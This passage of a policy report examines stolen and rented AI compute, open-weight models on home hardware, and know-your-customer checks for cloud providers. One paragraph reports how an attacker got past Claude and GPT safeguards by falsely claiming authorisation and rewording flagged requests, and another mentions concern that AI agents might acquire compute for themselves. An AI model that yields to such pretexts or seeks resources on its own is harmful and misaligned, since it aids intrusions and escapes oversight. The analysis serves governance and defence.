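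The intruder first used nine AI models at the company's expense, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. The intruder then tried five times to start a machine with eight H100s, but failed each time because Amazon had none free. The intruder did manage to start a machine with eight A100s, which cost $32.77 an hour. A script the intruder had stored in the company's account was meant to set up such a machine and train a model with 12 billion parameters on it.

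Training a model of that size from scratch on the usual 20 tokens per parameter takes

6 × 12 × 10⁹ × 240 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP

Eight A100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed would need almost nine months for this, at a cost of about $210,000. Adapting an existing model would take much less time and money, and the script looked for a saved model to continue from. But it relied on training code from an address that doesn't exist, which a language model had probably invented, so it couldn't have started training without further help. The intruder shut the machine down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark don't know why, and they consider it equally possible that the intruder wanted to resell access to the chips.

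### The Mycelium advertisement

In July 2026 the security company Flare reported an underground forum advertisement for a botnet for selling AI as a service. Morag (2026), in *Mycelium Framework*, calls it the first offer of its kind that Flare has seen. The seller promises software that infects Windows and Linux computers, records each computer's capabilities and assigns it suitable work.

The advertised botnet would divide work among three kinds of computers. Those with stolen access to a paid model like GPT-4 or Claude would handle the most demanding jobs, such as writing messages to deceive a particular executive. Those that can run an open-weight model themselves would write spam and simple fraudulent messages in bulk. The rest, with only an ordinary processor, would prepare data, search for targets or pass on tasks. The seller also offers password cracking, another job that splits easily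 into independent pieces.

The only AI work advertised is inference, not training large models, which is consistent with the limited memory and connection speed of home computers. In the highest grade, the infected computer only provides a stolen account, and the model runs in an AI company's data centre.

The seller showed no source code or proof that the software works. Flare searched its own records and other underground sources for the name and found nothing else about it. Morag thinks parts of the advertisement are exaggerated and that an AI model probably polished it, but still considers the offer technically credible because earlier malware did nearly everything it describes. That supports the idea that someone could build such a botnet, but it is weak evidence that this seller has, since a seller with a working network could have shown customers a few answers from a model on an infected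 machine. Flare also sells monitoring of underground forums, so it has a commercial reason to take such advertisements seriously.

### No known case of a botnet training a model

There is no well-documented public case of a botnet training an AI model. In June 2026 the website WebProNews, citing The Register, wrote that a Chinese botnet had trained one. But the China-linked botnet in the news that month was JDY, which Lumen's *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* describes as a scanner.

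The lack of cases among home computers fits the calculations for Folding@home and for hijacked gaming computers, but it is less reassuring for data-centre chips. Investigators can recognise miners by their well-known programs and connections to mining services. A training job on a hijacked Ray cluster would look much like the owner's normal work, so a short one might go unnoticed. A long one would be harder to hide, because the owner would eventually notice that the company's own jobs were slow.

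### Why thieves go to data centres

An A100 is far more useful to a thief than a gaming card in someone's home. On the assumptions used for the botnet of gaming computers, the machine with eight A100s that ran for five minutes could do as much arithmetic as the infected computers in about 200 homes.

Criminals hijack home devices in much larger numbers, but mostly for their internet connections. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the Kimwolf botnet had infected more than 2 million devices, two-thirds of them Android TV boxes. Its operators use them to relay traffic and flood websites with requests. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Quad7 Activity*, hackers linked to China use Quad7, a network of home and small-office routers, to guess passwords.

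The published cases probably overstate the difference. Oligo and Sysdig sell protection for servers and cloud accounts, so they are more likely to find thefts there than on a family's gaming computer, where illegal cryptocurrency mining also happens. But it makes sense for attackers who want to run AI to prefer data-centre chips and stolen accounts, because home graphics cards don't have enough memory for the best models.

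Concentrating chips in the data centres of a few companies therefore doesn't prevent theft. The thieves in these reports took advantage of customers who had left a server open or a key in a public place, and a hyperscaler's security staff can't correct every customer's mistakes. None of the reports describes a break-in to the internal systems of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Someone with a stolen account also gets past identity checks, because the provider checked the victim. Concentration also makes exposed servers easier to find. The ComfyUI attacker had a list of 105,210 addresses belonging to three cloud companies.

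A cloud company can block a stolen key or switch off a rented machine once it learns of the theft, but nobody can do the same for thousands of infected home computers at once. The known thefts have been small compared with what frontier training requires. Even if the large Ray cluster had contained 150 A100s, it would have had only about a thousandth of the computing power needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

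### Defences

Ordinary precautions would have prevented most of these thefts. Lumelsky and Elbaz advise keeping Ray behind a firewall and requiring a login for its dashboard. Anyscale offers a free tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from outside. Programs that scan code for known flaws are little help, because Ray is working as designed. The same precautions apply to ComfyUI, which often has no login.

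For cloud accounts, Brucato and Clark recommend using temporary credentials instead of permanent keys and giving each user and program only the permissions it needs. A company can also set a rule for all its accounts that allows only certain AI models and machine types. Such a rule could have stopped the intruder in November 2025 from using models the company never used and from starting an expensive machine. Logging all requests to AI models also helps, and that intruder checked that logging was off before using any model.

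Detecting hackers who are already inside a server is harder. Sastry and colleagues expected owners to notice them by monitoring energy and compute use, but both the Ray miners and SANSAR hid their use of the chips from the owner's software. Owners need a second measurement that the malware can't change, such as the power the server draws. A supposedly idle chip with 24 GB of data in its memory is also suspicious. Morag suggests learning each server's normal chip use and tracking where AI account keys are used.

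Stopping the miner doesn't clean an infected server. The ComfyUI malware had three ways of restarting the miner, and NadMesh leaves several hidden copies of itself. The safest course is to rebuild the server from a clean copy and replace every key and password that was on it, because stolen ones keep working after the malware is removed.

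## Open-weight models run on home computers

Someone with a gaming computer may not need to steal computing power. They can download an open-weight model and run it at home, where no company sees how they use it. The developer has already trained the model, so slow uploads and machines going offline no longer matter. The main limits are the computer's memory and the abilities of the models that fit in it.

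### Running a model without its safeguards

A company that runs its own model can scan requests for signs of misuse, block answers and close accounts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI models can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the weights can often undo this with a little more training. Users can sometimes get past refusals without retraining the model. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

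Safeguards on closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, also fail. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around this by rewording the flagged ones. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. Anthropic and OpenAI could have closed his accounts, but no company could stop him from running his own copy of Qwen.

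### How much memory a model needs

The memory for a model's weights is

M = N × b

where N is the number of parameters and b the number of bytes per parameter. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Users can round them to 4 bits, or half a byte, a technique called quantisation. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scaling factor for each. The rounded model is usually slightly worse, but takes up about a quarter of the memory.

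| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest suitable machine at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 15 billion | 30 GB | 7.5 GB | Mid-range gaming card (12 GB) |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | RTX 5090 (32 GB) |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 144 GB | 36 GB | Costly home machine (128 GB) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | Apple M3 Ultra workstation (512 GB) |
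| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB | Server |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 1,500 GB | Several servers |

A machine also needs memory for the text it is processing, so a model whose weights barely fit is of little use. At 4 bits per parameter, an RTX 5090 could hold the weights of a model with 64 billion parameters, but one with 30 to 40 billion leaves room for long documents. The newsletter *The Hardware Stood Still* reports that 128 GB is the most memory available at a consumer price and predicts that this will remain true until at least the end of 2026. Some enthusiasts get more memory by linking several computers.

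Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. All 30 billion must be in memory because the next token may need different ones. At 4 bits per parameter, the graphics card reads about 1.5 GB for each token, compared with 16 GB for EXAONE 4.0 32B. The memory speed of an RTX 5090 would allow up to 1,200 tokens per second instead of 110. This design makes home models much faster, but it doesn't reduce the memory they need, so it doesn't help fit Kimi K3.1 Pro onto a gaming card.

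### What a small model is enough for

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND, a US research organisation, examined what people could do with models of under 30 billion parameters. He began with test results for over 5,000 open models from a public ranking on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. For every date, he took the models that had reached a given average score and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For an average of 35 per cent, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

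The preprint is from January 2026, but Puri looked up many of his sources in May 2025, so the tenfold fall probably describes the year before that. It may also overstate the progress because, as Puri acknowledges, developers sometimes tune small models to do well on well-known tests. His measure also depends on what people upload. If hundreds of hobbyists publish variants of one good small model, the dividing line moves down without any new advance. But falling prices also suggest progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

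Puri then estimated the computing power that four kinds of abuse would take, basing each on real events:

- **Fraudulent emails:** about 10 messages to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
- **Political posts:** about 65,000 posts from 13,000 fake accounts in two weeks, as in a campaign around the Brexit referendum.
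- **Fake nude images:** around 100,000 pictures, based on the DeepNude app.
- **Voice cloning:** a telephone conversation in which software understands the victim, composes an answer and speaks it in a familiar voice within seconds.

He ran small text, image and speech models on a V100 and measured the operations and memory traffic for each task. He then varied model size, message length and campaign duration in thousands of combinations. To allow for steps he had left out, such as researching the victims, he multiplied the upper limits by ten. Ten V100s would still have been enough for every campaign, and he found that they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

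At 75 tokens each, the political posts come to about 4.9 million tokens. An RTX 5090 running a 7-billion-parameter model at 100 tokens per second could write them all in about 14 hours. A campaign of this size therefore doesn't need a botnet, although a botnet could produce far more text.

The estimate covers only computing. For the Ubiquiti case, Puri assumes that the criminals already control the company email accounts they write from. The political campaign would need 13,000 accounts that the platform doesn't delete, and the number of posts is weak evidence of how many voters changed their minds. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns.

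Some of the evidence is fairly strong, though. Puri cites an experiment in which models with only 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that persuaded people about as well as those of many larger models. In other experiments, programs that were tiny by current standards made faces and voices that people recognised as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent.

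Lowering the limits in compute rules would do little against such uses. Puri compared the campaigns with ordinary work, such as predicting the structures of 559 proteins, which takes between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. Writing the political posts takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. A limit low enough to cover the campaign would therefore also cover the protein research. Puri also claims that all five of his legitimate examples need more compute than any of the campaigns. That can't be right for the smallest two, a spam filter and a call centre's transcripts, which take less than 10¹⁵ FLOP, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

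Kembery (2024) argued in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that compute rules miss small models, models trained in secret, and models that anyone can download.

### How long the frontier takes to reach a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was six or seven months on three of its four measures and twelve on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. For example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B, a small model, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 less than eight months earlier, but GPT-5, a newer frontier model released in August, scored 69.

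Epoch AI warned that the real delay might be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests. For open models of all sizes, *How far behind are open models* found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on.

There seems to be no newer estimate for a single gaming card, but there are several for open-weight models of any size. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with closed models on an index that allows comparisons over several years. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude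 Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI put the average delay since January 2026 at four months, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks the models can complete. It also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap on that measure would narrow if both trends continued.

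However, the strongest open-weight models have grown much faster than the memory of home computers. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, needs about ten times the memory of an RTX 5090 when stored at 4 bits per parameter. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs almost fifty times the card's memory. Its abilities will reach gaming cards only when someone trains a far smaller model to match it. Developers often do this through distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers.

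Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. In AISI's hacking tests, it did about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. If Osman is right, these abilities will take about two years to get from the closed frontier to a gaming card, at least twice as long as Epoch AI estimated in 2025. This is one person's forecast, and distillation could shorten the delay. A range of six months to two years seems reasonable, with the longer delays more likely for difficult tasks like hacking than for writing convincing text.

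### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why small developers can keep matching older models but still trail the leaders. As chips and algorithms improve, training a model to a given standard gets cheaper. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. More people can therefore reach a given standard, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements let everyone train a better model for the same money, which is the performance effect. Companies with large budgets benefit from this too and are usually the first to reach new abilities, including dangerous ones.

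A simple formula shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, and a large developer spends R times as much as a small one. The small developer then reaches the large one's current level after

t = log R / log g

years. If costs fall fourfold a year, as CNAS expected, and the large developer spends a hundred times as much, the delay is 3.3 years. It stays at 3.3 years as long as the ratio of their budgets stays the same, even though both developers' models keep getting better. In practice, the largest companies have increased their spending faster than others, which lengthens the delay.

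The formula assumes that everyone trains their own models. When a company publishes a model's weights, home users only have to run the model, and the delay shrinks from years to months.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks on tasks where better models are no longer more useful. Programs could read handwritten digits almost perfectly by the early 2000s, so further progress gave nobody much advantage. The experiment with 7-billion-parameter models suggests that writing short persuasive texts may be close to this point. If so, wider access matters much more for spam than the lead of the biggest companies.

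### Whether defenders can use their lead

AI models have more room to improve at hacking, so owners of large data centres might use their stronger models to protect everyone else. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best US models to step 28.5. On a separate test of exploiting software flaws, they scored 32.2 and 76.2 per cent respectively (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

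That lead was large but didn't last long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer Kimi, whose weights came out in November, matches the closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It now thinks the gap has stayed broadly the same since July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure by a different method.

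AISI describes this delay as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws before everyone has similar tools. That may be enough time for a software company with a good security team, but it is very short for a hospital that has to test every update on old equipment.

Attackers can use a published security fix to work out how to exploit the flaw it corrects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish corrections to the code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used these corrections to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. Firefox's developers already knew about the flaws, so protecting users would have required faster updates rather than a stronger model for finding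 flaws.

Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, considers this exaggerated because an extortion gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos's view in the case of defences that many people have to install. Delangue's argument is stronger for services that one company can update for all its customers at once.

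Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities may favour attackers, which could make defence difficult even with a stronger model. For example, a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Controlling the physical materials may then be more effective, for instance by having companies check orders for synthetic DNA. Defence would also be difficult if advanced models were hard to control, since nobody could safely rely on them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, raised the related concern in 2024 that AI agents might one day acquire computing power for themselves.

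### Limiting what developers release

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers before publishing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The results below come from Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
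|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released version still solved well over twice as many as Kimi K3, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. It probably didn't remove more because finding and exploiting flaws relies largely on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 also used the filtered model.

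Filtering training data is harder to undo than refusal training. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and a little further training can bring it out again. After filtering, an attacker has to collect the missing material and teach it to the model. Fully retraining a model with 3 trillion parameters, at 16 bytes each, takes 48 TB of memory, as much as 600 H100s have. Other methods use less memory by adjusting only a small set of added numbers, but even they need servers for a model this large. Filtering might work better for knowledge that has little to do with a model's ordinary uses, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous.

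One company's restraint achieves little if others don't follow. Anyone who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which did better on Moonshot's test. A government could require only the developers in its own jurisdiction to filter their data or keep the weights private, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework covers certain closed models and apparently leaves out open ones.

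Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". He wrote in June 2026, just after the cyber security agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. He thinks governments should prepare for a time when everyone has a model as good as Claude Mythos 5 on their desk, and should put less effort into safeguards and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems.

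Less than six months later, an open-weight model reached that level in AISI's tests, which supports Uren's view of how fast such abilities spread. But the model doesn't yet run on home computers, and his conclusion that restrictions are hopeless goes too far. A few months' delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to fix flaws, because those flaws stay fixed when the next open model comes out. Better security is more urgent than restrictions, because it also protects against models that people have already downloaded.

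For now, the size of the best open-weight models gives governments another point of control, the cloud companies that rent out chips. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs the memory of at least 19 H100s, or three standard servers with eight chips each. Few criminals own such machines, but renting them costs only about $48 an hour at $2 per chip. Moonshot would not know what the customer did with its model. The cloud company would at least have the customer's name and a record of the payment, though an order for 24 chips is too ordinary to attract attention.

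## Know-your-customer checks for cloud providers

In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their AI chips, so investigators might have only a false name to work with. Chinese firms that couldn't legally buy the most advanced chips could still rent them. Egan and Heim proposed to close this gap with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks already carry out. A provider would have to establish who a large customer is, and who owns or controls it, before and while serving it.

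### Whom the scheme covers and what it requires

Companies that rent out enough AI chips for a frontier training run would have to check their customers. In 2023 these companies were mainly Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and NVIDIA. Egan and Heim wanted the option of including companies that use their own chips, but left the details to later research.

The checks would apply only to customers whose total compute exceeded a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the best models. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly and lower it if training became more efficient. Later that year, in a comment to the US Commerce Department, Egan and Heim supported the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order (Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service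 (IaaS)*). Training GPT-4 took roughly a fifth of that. The choice between the two thresholds matters more now, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, and the lower threshold might have covered some of them.

A customer above the threshold would give the provider its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address and a list of directors and senior managers. The provider would also need the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and every beneficial owner. A beneficial owner is a person who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would compare these details with official registers and ask what the customer wanted the compute for.

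Providers would have to report some customers to the government. Warning signs include being on a US sanctions list, having close ties to a country of concern, having unclear sources of money, or requesting far more compute than leading models use. Providers would also record each decision to grant or refuse compute above the threshold. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer who broke the rules.

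Providers can't always know in advance how much a customer will use. Egan and Heim therefore suggest counting chip-hours as they accumulate, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect unexpected heavy use to be rare, because anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team first.

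### What the scheme borrows from banks

US banks must identify their customers and the customers' owners, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim propose the same duties for cloud providers. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reports, but it also made some customers more evasive. Egan and Heim therefore want substantial fines for deliberate violations, and they suggest rewards for employees who report them.

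A know-your-customer scheme for cloud providers should cost much less than the banking rules, which cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can provide a bank account, and far fewer customers would want one.

In other ways the comparison with banks is too optimistic. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of each payment, while a cloud company can see that 10,000 chips are busy but usually not what they are computing, and some services prevent it from looking. It is also harder to say what should count as suspicious, because training a large model is generally legal, while money laundering is a crime.

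International cooperation may also be harder. Most governments want to catch money launderers and terrorists, and the Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7 in 1989, sets common standards for doing so. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and others, warns that some governments may keep their rules on AI compute loose to attract business, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes.

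One of the banking tools has also weakened since 2023. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule requiring companies to disclose their true owners would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. According to American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation*, the Trump administration has since removed 99.8 per cent of that rule's compliance burden. A cloud provider that suspects a customer is a shell company will have to do more of the investigating itself.

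### What a bill reveals

*Governing Through the Cloud* describes four roles for cloud companies. They can protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce rules by withdrawing service. They already hold much of the information they would need, mostly because they charge by the hour.

| Information | What it can reveal | Do providers already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
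| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is, if the details are genuine | Yes |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer can have used | Yes |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Yes |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The type and amount of work | Some do |
| The customer's code and data | Exactly what the customer is doing | No |

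A bill for chips and hours sets an upper limit on a training run:

C ≤ n × t × p

Here n is the number of chips, t the rental time in seconds and p the peak speed of one chip. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. That makes 28.8 million chip-hours, which cost $57.6 million at $2 each. With 16-bit numbers, the limit is

28.8 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At peak speed, the customer's chips could have performed slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At a more realistic 30 per cent of peak, they would have performed about 3.1 × 10²⁵, including experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer uses two to four times as much compute in total as the actual training takes, so the largest single run might have used between 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

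The bill doesn't show which number format the customer used. H100s are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the limit to about 2.05 × 10²⁶. A bill of this size is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the customer crossed the threshold.

Bills are much more useful for ruling customers out. Even in 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, 10²⁶ operations take 14 million H100-hours, which cost about $28 million at $2 an hour. A provider can ignore any customer with a smaller total H100 bill, without knowing anything about the work. This would rule out almost all cloud customers.

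A simple chip count could also mislead a provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* says a customer would need around 60,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 34 per cent of their peak speed, to reach 10²⁶ operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. About 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶, so a provider that only checked customers with 60,000 chips or more could miss a reportable run.

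### Recognising a training run

Power and network measurements can give a provider some idea of what its chips are doing. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly steady pace and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet, whereas a chatbot service constantly receives questions and sends answers. The six cloud companies interviewed for *Governing Through the Cloud* often already collected such measurements to improve their services.

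Researchers have trained software to use such data to tell jobs apart. One program, trained on more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Real customers' jobs would be harder to classify, because researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a small range of machines.

An error rate of 5 per cent would also be too high. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were reportable, the software would correctly flag nine or ten of them but raise about 50 false alarms. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, checking the declarations automatically and having staff follow up unclear cases. That seems workable for a provider with a few dozen very large customers, but not for one with thousands.

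These measurements don't show what a model is for, or whether its training data include, for example, the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. Confidential computing might eventually help. Chips such as the H100 can run a program in a protected area and certify facts about it, so a customer could prove that it had run a particular safety test without revealing the model. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this for AI oversight. For now, a provider can easily close an account but can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

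### The US attempt to make checks compulsory

The US government first became interested in cloud customers because of hacking, and later because of AI. In 2020 it emerged that hackers linked to Russia had entered US government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft cloud services. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers.

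The department asked for comments that September and received 21. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that the effort then stalled as the industry objected. Biden's October 2023 order revived it and added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help hackers.

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also handles export controls, published a draft rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft differs a good deal from Egan and Heim's scheme.

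| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | US draft rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to verify | Large users of AI compute, American or foreign | All foreign customers, even for free trials |
| Compute threshold for identity checks | About the level of GPT-4 | None |
| Owners to verify | All beneficial owners | Foreign beneficial owners |
| What providers report | Customers who match a high-risk profile | Training of certain large models by foreign customers |
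| Grounds for cutting off service | Breaking the rules of the scheme | A pattern of malicious cyber activity by a person or from a country |

Providers would collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses from all customers, because they would first have to find out which ones are foreign. They could choose how to verify the foreign customers. They would keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used. They would also have to make their foreign resellers carry out the same checks, and drop any reseller that failed to do so within 30 days.

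The draft did not specify which AI models would be large enough to report. Allison and Triolo point out that providers would have to rely on customers' own statements for some details, such as how the customers test a model for safety. The draft also gave the government no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. Its legal basis, a 1970s law on economic emergencies, could be challenged in court if presidents use it too freely.

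Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of 2024. But *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The department appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026. The parts on AI training and foreign resellers relied on Biden's order, which is no longer in force, while the basic identity checks come from Trump's 2021 order.

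If the draft has gone no further, US cloud companies still have no general duty to verify who uses their AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the export rule of November 2026, which gives data centres a narrower reason to find out whether a customer or its parent company is Chinese.

### Other countries and foreign clouds

Egan and Heim reviewed AI policy in the EU, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia in 2023 and described no comparable scheme. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, but those reports don't cover customers.

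If the US alone required checks, customers could avoid them by using providers elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure in 2024, but Huawei and Alibaba compete with them in some countries. The US draft didn't even count foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies as US providers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that the US and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar checks. This threat is credible for now because of NVIDIA's strong position, but it would give other countries another reason to develop their own chips. If they succeeded, the threat would no longer work.

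Allies may resist a scheme run from Washington. A group of French experts warned President Macron that the American plans endangered trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo prefer an agreement under which developers would report large training runs to their own governments, and cloud companies would only confirm that the report exists. This would be easier for Europeans to accept, though it would depend on each government taking the reports seriously.

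### Privacy and small providers

Egan and Heim respond to privacy concerns mainly by arguing that providers already know how many chips a customer uses and don't need to read any data. Nearly all customers above the threshold would be companies, which European privacy law protects less strictly than individuals. However, their directors and owners are individuals and would have to provide their home addresses and dates of birth. The US draft would affect many more people, because it covers any foreigner who rents a server.

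Foreign customers also have reason to worry about where the information might end up. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the US government used a surveillance law in 2022 to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the US. The paper suggests that providers could keep most records to themselves and report only suspected violations, if necessary to the government of the customer's own country.

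Small providers have more reason to object to the US draft than to Egan and Heim's scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the draft would affect 25 to 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every US telecommunications reseller, most of which probably don't sell cloud services. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from i2Coalition, a trade body of mostly small and medium-sized companies, such as web hosts and data centres.

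A high compute threshold would exempt nearly all small cloud providers from know-your-customer checks. A provider with 1,000 H100s would need 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, even if every chip ran continuously at its full 8-bit speed. It could reach a threshold of 10²⁵ in less than two months. Regulators who lower the threshold to keep up with more efficient training will therefore have to extend the checks to smaller companies.

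### False identities and divided work

Someone could evade identity checks by stealing an account, using a front company or forging documents, and AI has made forgery easier. When the Commerce Department asked for comments in 2021, some respondents argued that skilled hackers would get past any check.

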